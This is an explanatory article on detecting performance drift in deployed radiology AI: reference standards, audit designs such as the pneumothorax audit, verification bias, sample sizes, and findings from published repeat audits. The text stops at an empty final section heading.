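# Radiologist feedback as evidence of performance drift in deployed imaging AI

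## How imaging AI is used, and why its accuracy changes

Imaging AI is software that analyses medical images, such as radiographs, CT scans and mammograms, and gives its results to the people who read them. Hospitals use it to move urgent scans up the reading list and to mark and measure suspected findings. The manufacturer tests a tool before sale on images collected for the purpose. After installation, the tool is used with one hospital's scanners, patients and working habits, all of which change over the years. Performance drift is a change over time in how accurately a deployed AI tool does its task. Accuracy can rise or fall, but the falls are what harm patients, and they usually produce no error message. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, see the tool's output every working day beside the image it came from, so their opinion of it is an obvious but imperfect source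 of evidence about drift.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on it in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) belong to radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a software company's release about an earlier count of the same list, explains that "radiology" refers to the FDA panel that reviewed the device, that the FDA does not regard the list as complete, and that authorisation does not measure clinical use. Some entries also do not read images. Innolitics, a consultancy, found that 23 of the 86 AI devices the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026 were AI inside scanners, sensors and other hardware.

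Almost all the devices on the list, 1,553 by Mesko's count, came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and doesn't need a new clinical trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. People therefore learn most of what they know about a tool's performance in ordinary care after it is installed.

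### One radiograph, from scanner to signed report

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain. The doctor suspects a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse, and requests a chest radiograph. A radiographer takes it, and the X-ray machine's detector records a raw signal. Software in the machine turns that signal into a grey picture by adjusting contrast, sharpening edges and suppressing noise. The machine sends the picture to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where radiologists store and view images, and a copy goes to the AI tool.

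The tool computes a score for pneumothorax, say 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the tool sends a flag to the PACS, often with an outline or a coloured patch over the suspicious area. If the score is below, the tool sends a negative result or, in some installations, nothing. By this point the emergency doctor has often looked at the radiograph and begun treatment. The radiologist later reads the examination, dictates a report and signs it.

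The radiologist's best chance to notice an AI error comes while the image and the AI result are on the screen together. A false alarm is easy to see because the outline surrounds, for example, a fold of skin with no pneumothorax under it. A miss is harder to notice because the radiologist has to find the pneumothorax without help and then register that the tool did not find it. If both miss it, the error may come to light days later, when a CT scan shows the air, but whoever reads the CT has little reason to look up the AI result for the earlier radiograph. It is also easy to overlook that the tool did not process an image at all, because on a busy list an empty space looks much like a negative result. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, its guidance for UK hospitals, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) therefore tells departments to check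 whether the AI is processing all the images it should, as well as whether its findings are right.

What the radiologist notices also depends on how the department has set up the tool. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, describes four modes of use. When the AI is a second reader, the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing its result, so a difference between the two stands out. When it is a concurrent reader, its result is on the screen from the start. When it is a first reader, it analyzes the image before the radiologist does and directs attention to what it has marked. In triage mode, the department uses its result to order the reading list.

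The earlier the radiologist sees the result, the more room there is for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Brady and colleagues write that this bias can lead a person to overlook the tool's failure or act on its wrong answer despite contrary evidence, and that tiredness and short staffing may make it worse. The FDA seems unwilling to rely on users to detect performance problems. In April 2026 the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that the agency had turned down arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review and had rejected a broad claim about users' ability to detect such problems.

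### Triage, detection and measurement

A triage tool changes the order in which radiologists read scans. For example, a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans moves suspicious ones to the top of the on-call list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a triage error causes a delay. If the tool misses a bleed, the scan waits its ordinary turn. The radiologist who eventually reads it sees the bleed and reports it correctly, but may not notice that the tool should have moved the scan up the list.

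A detection tool marks a finding, such as the pneumothorax above. It makes an error when it marks the wrong place or fails to mark a finding.

A measurement tool returns a number, typically the volume of a lung nodule, a small spot that may be an early cancer. The nodule's growth from one scan to the next determines the patient's care. A volume that is 20% too large does not look wrong, and to catch the error, the radiologist would have to measure the nodule again by hand, which also gives varying results. Casual comments from even conscientious users are therefore likely to be weak evidence of drift in this kind of tool.

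Many products combine these functions, and a hospital then has to watch each function separately, since one can drift while the others hold steady.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Measuring a tool's accuracy requires a reference standard, which is whatever is taken as the truth about each patient. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but accepts the radiology report or follow-up imaging where those do not exist. Each examination then falls into one of four groups. The counts below are invented and include a high share of pneumothoraces, as a hospital with a busy chest-surgery ward might have.

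| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags it | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| AI does not flag it | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of real pneumothoraces that the AI flags: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of examinations without a pneumothorax that the AI leaves unflagged: 855 / (855 + 45) = 95%.
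- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right: 90 / (90 + 45) = 67%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged examinations that really have no pneumothorax: 855 / (855 + 10) = 98.8%.

The flag rate, the share of examinations that the AI marks as abnormal, is 135 / 1,000, or 13.5%. Calculating it requires no reference standard. For a measurement tool, the counts are less useful than the difference between the tool's value and a trusted one.

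If the manufacturer lowers the threshold, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, because more of the ten missed cases score above it and so do more of the 855 true negatives.

Radiologists experience PPV most directly because they see every flag, and here one flag in three is false. They have no comparable experience of sensitivity, which depends on ten misses scattered among 865 unflagged examinations.

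Now suppose that the chest-surgery ward moves to another hospital, and only 20 in every 1,000 radiographs show a pneumothorax. Keep sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 95%. The AI flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2; of the other 980 examinations it wrongly flags 49. PPV is now 18 / 67, or 27%. Nearly three flags in four are false, and the radiologists could reasonably complain that the tool has got worse. Yet it still finds nine in ten pneumothoraces and still wrongly flags only one in twenty of the examinations without one. The general formula, with p for prevalence (the share of examinations in which the condition is present), is:

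PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Whether this counts as performance drift depends on the measure. PPV has fallen, and the extra false alarms per real finding burden the people who check them. But a new version of the AI is not the obvious remedy, and a hospital that acted on the complaints alone could end up looking for a software fault that doesn't exist.

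### Causes of change

An imaging machine's processing software strongly affects how an image looks, and an AI tool can be sensitive to differences that a radiologist barely notices. After a routine software upgrade to a mammography system, a breast-screening AI tripled its recall rate and flagged nearly half of all examinations, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. A new scanner, dose setting or reconstruction method can have a similar effect.

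The AI itself may change when its manufacturer issues a new version, which is in effect a different tool under the same name. In another of the College's cases, an audit compared two versions of a lung-nodule tool and found that they gave different nodule counts for 80% of the scans.

Patients also change, as they did when the surgical ward left, and they can differ in more than disease prevalence. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI degrades (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), gives the example of a model trained on elderly people that a hospital then uses on younger ones. In radiology, this could happen to a chest tool when its hospital takes over the imaging for a university clinic. The Royal College of Radiologists also lists changes in referral pathways, which are easy to overlook. If family doctors gain direct access to chest CT, the AI will receive scans from healthier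 people with smaller and earlier disease, even though the town's population hasn't changed.

A tool's accuracy can change when diagnostic criteria change, even if the scanner, the patients and the AI stay the same. Suppose a department follows up lung nodules of 5 mm or larger and uses a tool that flags nodules of that size. If new guidance raises the department's threshold to 6 mm, every flag on a 5 mm nodule becomes a false positive by the department's own standard.

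Accuracy can also fall when a tool is used on patients it wasn't designed for. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital runs a head-CT triage tool designed for adults, but children's scans go to the same reading list. The tool fails to prioritise a child with a bleed. The radiographer has seen the abnormality but assumes the AI will move the scan up the list, and the report comes several hours late. The College adds that the American College of Radiology warned in 2022 of an AI tool that had failed to detect a bleed in a child's head. If a tool has always received a few children's scans, the defect is constant. Such misuse is drift only if it grows, for example when a tool starts to receive children's scans after two hospitals merge their lists.

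Changes in how systems exchange data can affect an AI tool's accuracy. In *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, consensus recommendations of the European Society of Radiology, Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) list "interoperability upgrades" as a cause alongside population shifts and evolving clinical practice. After a PACS upgrade, for instance, a tool that expects frontal chest images might start receiving side views.

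### Why a locked model can drift

A locked model's internal parameters stay fixed after release, so it will return the same score for the same image file three years later. An adaptive model keeps learning from new cases. The FDA used to stress this distinction, but Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* notes that the agency's recent discussion paper on generative AI leaves it out.

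The accuracy of a locked model can still change. Accuracy depends on how well the tool's output matches the true condition of the patients actually examined, and the images, the patients and the definition of disease can all change while the software stays the same. Mesko attributes the gap between pre-market tests and real-world performance to these technologies' capacity to evolve and learn. That is one possible reason, but most of the causes above can occur without any learning.

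Guan and colleagues put this in terms of probability. Write X for what the model receives (here, the image) and Y for the truth about the patient. They distinguish three kinds of shift:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not: the images are different, but a given image still means the same thing. The younger patients are an example.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not: disease becomes rarer or commoner, but looks the same when it is there.
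- In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes: the same image now counts as a different diagnosis, as with the 5 mm nodule.

These definitions explain the arithmetic in the surgical ward example. Sensitivity is the probability of a flag when disease is present, so for a locked model it depends only on what diseased images look like, which is P(X | Y). Under pure label shift, P(X | Y) stays the same, so sensitivity and specificity do too, while PPV and NPV change. Pure label shift is probably uncommon in a hospital, though. When the surgical patients leave, the images no longer include their chest drains and particular pattern of trapped air, and the remaining pneumothoraces may be easier or harder for the tool to find.

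Data drift is a change over time in the images or patients that the tool receives. It may or may not alter accuracy. A hospital can replace an X-ray machine, see the average brightness of its images jump, and find that the AI performs exactly as before. Performance drift without data drift happens as well: the changed nodule criterion is one case, a new AI version another. (Guan and colleagues count concept shift as a form of data shift, which is a wider use of the term.)

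The two call for different checks. Data monitoring, as Guan and colleagues define it, compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of a reference period and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a chosen limit. It doesn't require any patient's diagnosis. Model monitoring checks the model's outputs. When the correct diagnoses are known, it tests whether a measure such as sensitivity has fallen below its baseline by more than a set margin. When they aren't, the hospital can still compare the pattern of outputs, such as the flag rate, with the earlier pattern. An alarm based only on inputs or outputs shows that something has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the model has become less accurate.

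Guan and colleagues also describe calibration drift, which matters for tools that display a probability. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the cases scored at 80% turn out to have the disease. They cite a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but their predicted risks came to match actual outcomes less closely. A radiologist could easily miss this kind of drift, because the most suspicious scans would still be at the top of the list.

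Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time at the same site. A tool may also do worse at a hospital than in the manufacturer's tests from the first day because the scanners and patients there differ, but that is a difference between sites, not drift. Sudden drift after an upgrade is much easier to spot than a decline of a point or two a year.

### Who watches the device

Three terms for checking a device after sale are easy to mix up.

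Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's legal duty to collect and review experience with a device once it is on the market. In the European Union, this duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, whose definition of a medical device includes software.

Post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF) is part of that surveillance. The manufacturer keeps collecting clinical data from real use to confirm that the device is safe and performs as claimed, and to find risks that were unknown at launch. The law uses the term "follow-up" in the title of Annex XIV, "Clinical evaluation and post-market clinical follow-up", as reproduced in TÜV NORD's *Medical Device Regulation*. Radiologists will also see PMCF expanded as "post-market clinical feedback", which Cuocolo and colleagues use in their abstract and introduction,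 although they head their section on the subject "follow-up". "Feedback" fits their recommendation that the surveillance platform also record users' feedback and show it to colleagues in the same hospital. But the legal term covers more than user comments, and PMCF is the manufacturer's duty, so a department that sends complaints to the vendor is contributing to the vendor's PMCF rather than carrying out its own.

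Post-deployment monitoring is the hospital's own checking of a tool it uses. The Royal College of Radiologists compares it to the MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for British cars. Even the College uses the terms loosely, and one of its appendices calls an audit by a hospital a "post-market surveillance audit". The safest way to tell post-deployment monitoring from post-market surveillance is to check who is doing the work. Few radiologists seem familiar with this area. In a survey that Cuocolo and colleagues cite, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the Medical Device Regulation and post-market surveillance.

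### Four sources of evidence

A hospital can use four kinds of evidence to check whether a tool has drifted. Voluntary feedback consists of comments, ratings and error flags that radiologists choose to give. It takes few resources to collect, but Cuocolo and colleagues prefer that institutions gather data systematically rather than rely on individual physicians to volunteer it. A local audit compares the AI output with a reference standard on a defined set of examinations, and is the most direct way to estimate sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. Radiology reports exist for almost every examination, so a hospital can compare them with the AI output on a large scale and track the disagreement rate, the share of examinations on which the two differ. Images and system logs record scanner models, software versions, failed analyses and flag rates, and a hospital can use them to detect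 a change before anyone has established the correct diagnosis for any patient.

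## Setting a baseline and repeating the local audit

A single audit gives a tool's accuracy over one period. To find out whether accuracy has changed, a hospital needs at least two audits done in the same way, and it should do the first before the tool can influence anyone's work. The procedure is:

1. Record the tool's version, its settings and the patients it is meant for.
2. Choose a reference standard.
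3. Run the tool in shadow mode, which means on live examinations but without showing its output to clinicians.
4. Measure its accuracy during that period. This is the baseline.
5. Go live.
6. Repeat the audit by the same method, at regular intervals and after any change to the AI or the scanners.

### Recording the tool and running it in shadow mode

Since October 2024, UK regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as radiographs and CT scans. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the inventory must include the company, the brand name, the current version, the year of first installation and the year the current version went into use. A department that wants to connect a fall in accuracy with an update needs the full date of the update, not just the year.

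An AI tool's settings matter as much as its software version. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow-mode trial in seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The tool can recognise 124 findings on a chest radiograph, and the trusts had to choose which of them should move a radiograph up the reading list. With 18 findings selected, the tool prioritised 90.8% of lung cancers at a specificity of 90.0%. With 41 findings, the same software prioritised 97.3%, but specificity fell to 62.7%. The trusts settled on 32 findings, which prioritised 95.9% of cancers at a specificity of 79.1%. If a department edits such a list between two audits, the edit will change the results, and the department may mistake that change for a fault in the AI.

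The record should also state which patients the tool is for. The College advises hospitals to have the vendor confirm in writing which population it used to train and validate the model. A hospital may narrow the population further. Brady and colleagues suggest running a pneumothorax tool only on inpatients, among whom pneumothorax is more common, so that radiologists see fewer false alarms. If the hospital later extends the tool to outpatients, PPV will fall for the reason given in the surgical ward example.

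Hospitals with several makes of scanner need a baseline for each. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that a breast-screening AI performed considerably worse on Philips machines than on Siemens and GE machines, even with a separate threshold for each make. Without separate baselines, a department can't tell whether a later drop in performance affects every machine or only a new one.

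Shadow mode protects patients while the department learns how the tool behaves. It also helps the audit, because radiologists write their reports without knowing the AI result, so each report is an independent opinion to compare it with. After go-live, the reports are no longer independent. Shadow mode doesn't show how staff will use the tool, however, so Mayo Clinic tests this in a separate stage. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for the clinic's 17 internally developed algorithms. The team first checks that the right images reach the algorithm and that results come back in time. Volunteer radiologists then use it on live cases in a reader study. After that, the clinic releases it to everyone, usually at one site first.

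Many hospitals already use AI tools for which they never measured a baseline. They can still measure one by running the tool on archived examinations from before go-live, whose reports the AI could not have influenced. The version tested must be the one now in use. Brady and colleagues note that a local accuracy test doesn't require the tool to be in the clinical workflow, and *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* names a platform for such tests, the American College of Radiology's AI-LAB.

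### Choosing a reference standard

The reference standard determines what counts as an error, so it has to stay the same from one audit to the next. The best standards take a long time to obtain and aren't available for every patient.

Pathology, the laboratory examination of tissue, is the strongest evidence for cancer. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 100 mammography examinations from Moscow that was built using pathology. Two radiologists had access to any biopsy from the 12 months after each examination. They classified malignant cases by biopsy and consensus, but benign cases by consensus alone, since doctors rarely take tissue from a breast that looks normal. Pathology can't be used to confirm pneumothorax because there is no tissue to examine.

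Follow-up covers later scans, cancer registries and the patient's clinical course. For a pneumothorax, it usually means a CT scan soon after the radiograph, because the air can appear or disappear within days. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compared 940 chest radiographs with CT and allowed at most two days between them for conditions that change quickly. The pairs included only 21 pneumothoraces and came from patients whose doctors had ordered a CT, who are probably sicker than average. CT also shows small abnormalities that nobody could see on a radiograph, and the study excluded several of these, including nodules under 6 mm. An audit that counts them as AI misses will find a lower sensitivity, so a department needs to decide at the start whether to test the AI against all the abnormalities the patient had or only those visible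 on the radiograph.

The Manchester trusts' two-month shadow period was too short for follow-up to show which patients had lung cancer. Bramley and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity on older radiographs from 1,282 patients with lung cancer, identified through the regional cancer registry. For specificity, they used 13,802 radiographs from the shadow period and assumed that 1% showed a cancer. Varying this assumption from 0.5% to 2% only moved specificity between 78.7% and 79.9%, because so few of the patients have cancer either way. The sensitivity of 95.9% needs more caution because it applies to cancers that radiologists had already noticed. The registry group left out every cancer for which the original report had described no abnormality. Some of the paper's authors also worked for the AI's manufacturer.

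An expert panel gives an answer within days or weeks, but specialists have to find the time. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, Abed, Hergan and colleagues (2025) at University Hospital Salzburg had a thoracic and a cardiac radiologist agree on each scan. The radiologists could see earlier images and laboratory values but not the AI result, because automation bias can affect experts too. Panels can still be wrong. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, an evaluation of 522 chest radiographs, the AI had apparently missed two abnormalities. A follow-up CT showed that one of these patients had nothing wrong, which halved the number of misses. The other had a lung nodule that proved to be cancer.

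The radiology report takes no extra work to obtain and is available within hours or days, but it omits whatever the radiologist missed. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software* cites two studies of software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, on scans ordered for other reasons. In one, the software found 59 emboli that the reports did not mention. In the other, it found 25 unreported emboli in a group of 3,089 scans, about 68 (2.2%) of which showed an embolus. An audit that treated those reports as correct would have counted all 25 as false alarms.

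| Reference standard | Cost | Delay | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Moderate: staff must link records | Weeks to a year | Exists only for patients who had tissue taken |
| Follow-up | Moderate: staff must search records | Days to years | Disease changes in the meantime; only some patients have further tests |
| Expert panel | High: specialists must re-read images | Days to weeks | Experts disagree and can overlook things |
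| Radiology report | Very low | Hours to days | Radiologists miss findings, and after go-live the AI influences them |

A sensible compromise for most detection tools is to compare the AI's output with the radiology report and send only the disagreements for expert review. The pneumothorax audit in the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance works this way.

### The College's pneumothorax audit

The College describes a manual version and a text-search version. A department runs the audit in shadow mode and repeats it after go-live.

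In the manual version, the auditor collects every chest radiograph that the AI flagged over a set period and checks the image and report to decide whether each flag was right. The proportion of flags that were right is the PPV. For each real pneumothorax, the auditor also checks whether the emergency department's notes mentioned it before the radiology report arrived. If the emergency doctors had already seen it, the AI could not have sped up the diagnosis. A small department can do this with a list of flagged cases and a few hours of a radiologist's time.

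The text-search version uses all the radiographs. A keyword search or language-processing software finds the reports that mention a pneumothorax and ignores phrases such as "no pneumothorax". The auditor then compares each report with the AI result and accepts the answer if they agree. If they differ, an expert radiologist looks at the image and decides which is correct, a step called adjudication.

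The table of right and wrong answers covers 1,000 radiographs, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. The AI flagged 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 45 of the other 900. Suppose the radiologists' reports mention 94 of the 100 pneumothoraces and contain no false alarms, and the AI flagged five of the six that the radiologists missed.

| | Report mentions pneumothorax | Report does not |
|---|---|---|
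| AI flags it | 85 | 50 |
| AI does not flag it | 9 | 856 |

The expert reviews 59 images instead of 1,000. Of the 50 flags that the reports did not support, five are pneumothoraces that the radiologists missed and 45 are false alarms. The nine pneumothoraces that the AI missed are all real. This gives 90 true positives and 9 false negatives, for an estimated sensitivity of 90 / 99, or 91%. The true figure is 90%, because one pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist missed is still among the 856 agreed negatives, which the expert did not review.

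The enhanced detection rate (EDR) measures how much the AI could add to the radiologists' own detection. The College defines it as the number of additional true positives found by the AI divided by all confirmed pneumothoraces, here 5 / 99, or 5.1%. Brady and colleagues divide by the number of reports that mention the condition, which gives 5 / 94, or 5.3%. The difference is small, but a department should keep to one formula. A bigger risk is counting unconfirmed AI findings, which would raise the rate to 50 / 94, or 53%. The text in Brady and colleagues refers to true positives, but their table defines the numerator as AI-positive examinations where the report doesn't mention the condition, without stating that someone must confirm them first.

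The College's protocol has a similar problem because it defines a false positive as a flag "not confirmed in report". Taken literally, this definition would count the five findings that the AI caught and the report missed as errors, lowering the PPV from 67% to 63%. After adjudication, the label should follow the expert's decision.

The College adds that full adjudication may be unnecessary if the aim is only to detect a change, provided that the department uses the same method every time. That is reasonable for comparing two audits in live use, but less safe for comparing shadow mode with live use, because the reports change at go-live. Suppose that the AI does not change. Radiologists now see its flags and report the five pneumothoraces they would have missed, but they also trust its negative results too much and overlook four of the nine it misses that they used to catch. The audit finds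 90 true positives and 5 false negatives. Measured sensitivity rises from 91% to 95%, and the disagreement rate falls from 5.9% to 5.0%. Both figures look like an improvement, but the true sensitivity is still 90% and five patients now have an unreported pneumothorax.

### Why the audit must include AI-negative cases

The manual version gives PPV but not sensitivity, because an auditor who opens only flagged cases never sees the findings the AI failed to flag. The auditor would count no misses, so any tool would appear to have 100% sensitivity.

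The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged examinations too. Suppose that an AI processes 10,000 examinations and flags 500. The auditor reviews all 500 and finds that 400 were flagged correctly. The auditor also reviews 475 of the 9,500 unflagged examinations, or one in twenty, and identifies two findings that the AI missed.

| | Examinations | Reviewed | Findings among those reviewed | Estimated findings in all |
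|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-positive | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| AI-negative | 9,500 | 475 | 2 | 40 |

Each sampled negative represents 20 negatives, so the two misses imply about 40 in total. Sensitivity is 400 / (400 + 40), or 91%. PPV is 400 / 500, or 80%.

An auditor who forgot the weighting would overestimate sensitivity at 99.5% (400 / 402). They would also underestimate specificity at 83%, because the reviewed cases contain 473 true negatives and 100 false positives. The weighted specificity is 99%. This distortion, called verification bias, arises whenever the AI's result affects the chance that someone checks a case and the calculation ignores this.

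The estimate of 91% is also uncertain because it depends on just two cases. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 475 runs from about 0.05% to 1.5%. Applied to 9,500 examinations, that is 5 to 144 misses, or a sensitivity from 99% down to 74%. Even if the sample had contained no misses, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size, which here allows about 60 misses and a sensitivity as low as 87%.

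If the auditor reviewed four times as many negatives and found 8 misses in 1,900, the estimate would still be 91%, but the range would narrow to about 84% to 96%. Combining the sample with a text search takes less work. The auditor reviews every unflagged examination whose report mentions the finding, which catches most of the misses, and then reviews a random sample of the rest to look for findings that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

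Random review of negatives becomes more important as radiologists do less of the reading. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss AI that would report normal chest radiographs without a radiologist, which UK regulations currently prohibit. No human report would then exist to compare with the AI result, so they propose that radiologists read a random sample of the radiographs that the AI classified as normal.

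### How many cases an audit needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the condition. If the AI detects 45 of 50 pneumothoraces, sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. This is the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest textbook formula when numbers are small. With p for the observed proportion, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96, it is:

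(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a second audit finds 40 of 50, or 80%, the measured fall is ten points, but the interval for the difference runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%, each audit needs about 200 confirmed pneumothoraces. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires nearly 700 in each audit.

Few hospitals could collect 50 pneumothoraces quickly. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* found a pneumothorax in 0.38% of radiographs from an emergency department. At that rate, a hospital needs about 13,000 radiographs to obtain 50. The study's sensitivity of 100% for pneumothorax therefore depends on very few cases. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* used random samples of 200 outpatient and 200 inpatient radiographs. Sensitivity was 80%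 for outpatients (4 of 5 pneumothoraces, interval 45% to 100%) and 76% for inpatients (19 of 25, interval 59% to 93%). The outpatient interval is so wide that the figure is practically useless as a baseline.

A department can speed up the audit by adding known pneumothoraces from its archive, as the Manchester trusts did with lung cancer. It can calculate sensitivity from this collection if the archived cases are as subtle as those in daily practice, but it can't calculate PPV because it chose the prevalence itself.

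Disagreement rates are easier to collect. The College gives an example in which the disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, and suggests that this could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring for a time. It leaves sample size to local decision. The number of cases needed in each audit is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

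The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, the probability of detecting a real rise. With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.08, n is about 320. With 100 cases in each audit, the power is only about 34%, so the department would fail to confirm a real rise about two times in three. If it found 3 disagreements in the first hundred and 8 in the second, the interval for the change would run from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 11.

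The number of radiographs an audit needs also depends on which cases count toward the 320. If the disagreement rate covers all chest radiographs, a busy hospital can collect 320 in a few days. But the College refers to the disagreement rate "for pneumothorax cases". If that means only patients who have a pneumothorax, the emergency department above would need about 84,000 radiographs per audit. A department should specify in its protocol which cases form the denominator before the first audit.

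Eight disagreements are still worth reviewing in a department with only 100 cases. Looking at eight images takes a few minutes, and they may all come from one new machine. The calculation matters when someone wants to claim that the rate has or hasn't risen.

Much smaller samples can be enough when a department can run two versions of an AI on the same scans, because differences between patients then cancel out. The hospital in the College's lung-nodule example, where the versions disagreed on the number of nodules, compared them this way. For about 20% of patients, the difference in nodule size was large enough to change follow-up. A department can see that such an update needs attention without a reference standard, but it needs one to find out which version is right.

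### What repeat audits have found

The Salzburg audit is a rare example of a team repeating its own method. Abed and colleagues tested a pulmonary embolism tool made by Aidoc on scans from about three weeks in autumn 2021, and again in April 2022. Sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9% and specificity from 94.3% to 96.7%. They interpret this as an improvement and suggest the algorithm may have adapted to the hospital.

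The audits are too small to support that. The first covered 59 scans and the second 46, and the percentages correspond to 11 of 13 emboli and 10 of 11. The 95% intervals are roughly 58% to 96% and 62% to 98%. The two figures may also follow different rules. Abed and colleagues state that they excluded scans the AI did not process. In the first period the experts found 13 emboli, 2 of them on unprocessed scans. Excluding those leaves 11, and no whole number out of 11 gives 84.6%. The first figure may therefore count the two unprocessed emboli as misses, while the second leaves out the one unprocessed embolus of its period. If both counted them as misses, sensitivity would be 85% and then 83%.

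Unprocessed scans also affected the results in Dublin. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026) compared the last four months of 2022, before their hospital introduced an Aidoc tool, with the same months of 2023. They searched the reports for words such as "embolus" and "filling defect", read every match, and used the reports as the reference standard. The AI detected 21 of 32 incidental emboli on the scans it processed, a sensitivity of 65.6%. But it did not process 1,179 of the 5,523 eligible scans, and counting the three emboli on those scans lowers its sensitivity to 60%. Much of the gap in processing came from a local fault in how the system selected images, which the hospital corrected near the end of the period. A hospital should report the algorithm's sensitivity on processed scans and also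 its sensitivity across all eligible scans, which reflects what patients actually get.

This was a before-and-after study of radiologists' reports, however, and not a repeat audit of the AI. Radiologists reported 17 incidental emboli in 4,888 scans in 2022 and 35 in 5,523 scans in 2023. No AI ran in 2022, so its sensitivity of 65.6% cannot be compared with an earlier figure. That figure may also be too high, because radiologists had the AI's alerts in 2023 and were more likely to report the emboli it flagged than the ones it missed.

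Larger samples can also be hard to interpret. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* examined about 1,600 cases from each of the three years after a hospital launched an AI system. The share of modified nodule diagnoses was 7.2%, 8.4% and 6.1% in successive years, and a test for trend found nothing significant (p = 0.21). But a trend test is designed to detect a steady rise or fall. A chi-squared test on the published counts, which checks for any difference among the three years, gives p of about 0.04. The second year may have differed in a way that the trend test was unlikely to detect. The cause could also lie with the radiologists or the patients, since a modified diagnosis is not a confirmed AI error.

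In Moscow, Vasilev and colleagues combined a fixed test set with fresh samples. They ran the AI on the same 100 examinations after the developer's updates, and sensitivity rose from 62% to 85% and specificity from 84% to 93%. An expert also reviewed a random sample of live examinations every month, 20 at first and later 80, for a total of 1,160. The expert's average score for the AI's output rose from 63.4 to 72.0 out of 100. Some authors worked for the developer, and a developer can tune a model to examinations that are used repeatedly for testing, so the gains in sensitivity and specificity may partly result from reusing the same 100 examinations.

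The fixed set is good for comparing versions of the AI, but its images date from 2018 to 2020, so they don't include newer scanners or patients. Fresh samples do, but they contain very little disease. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* puts cancer detection in ordinary screening at about 5 per 1,000, so a monthly sample of 80 would contain a cancer less than half the time. A sample that size can reveal badly placed marks and frequent false alarms, but it has too few cancers to reveal a fall in sensitivity.

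A department can also alter a fixed set of scans to find out which changes in imaging are dangerous. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a publicly available nodule model on 21 CT scans with 126 nodules, before and after degrading the scans by computer. The model found 57 nodules on the originals, 53 with added noise that imitated half the radiation dose, and only 33 with slices blurred to imitate a thickness of 5 mm. The scans were few, the degradation was artificial and the model performed poorly even on the originals, so the numbers won't carry over to a commercial product. The method can still help a department decide which protocol changes should trigger a new audit.

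### How often to repeat the audit

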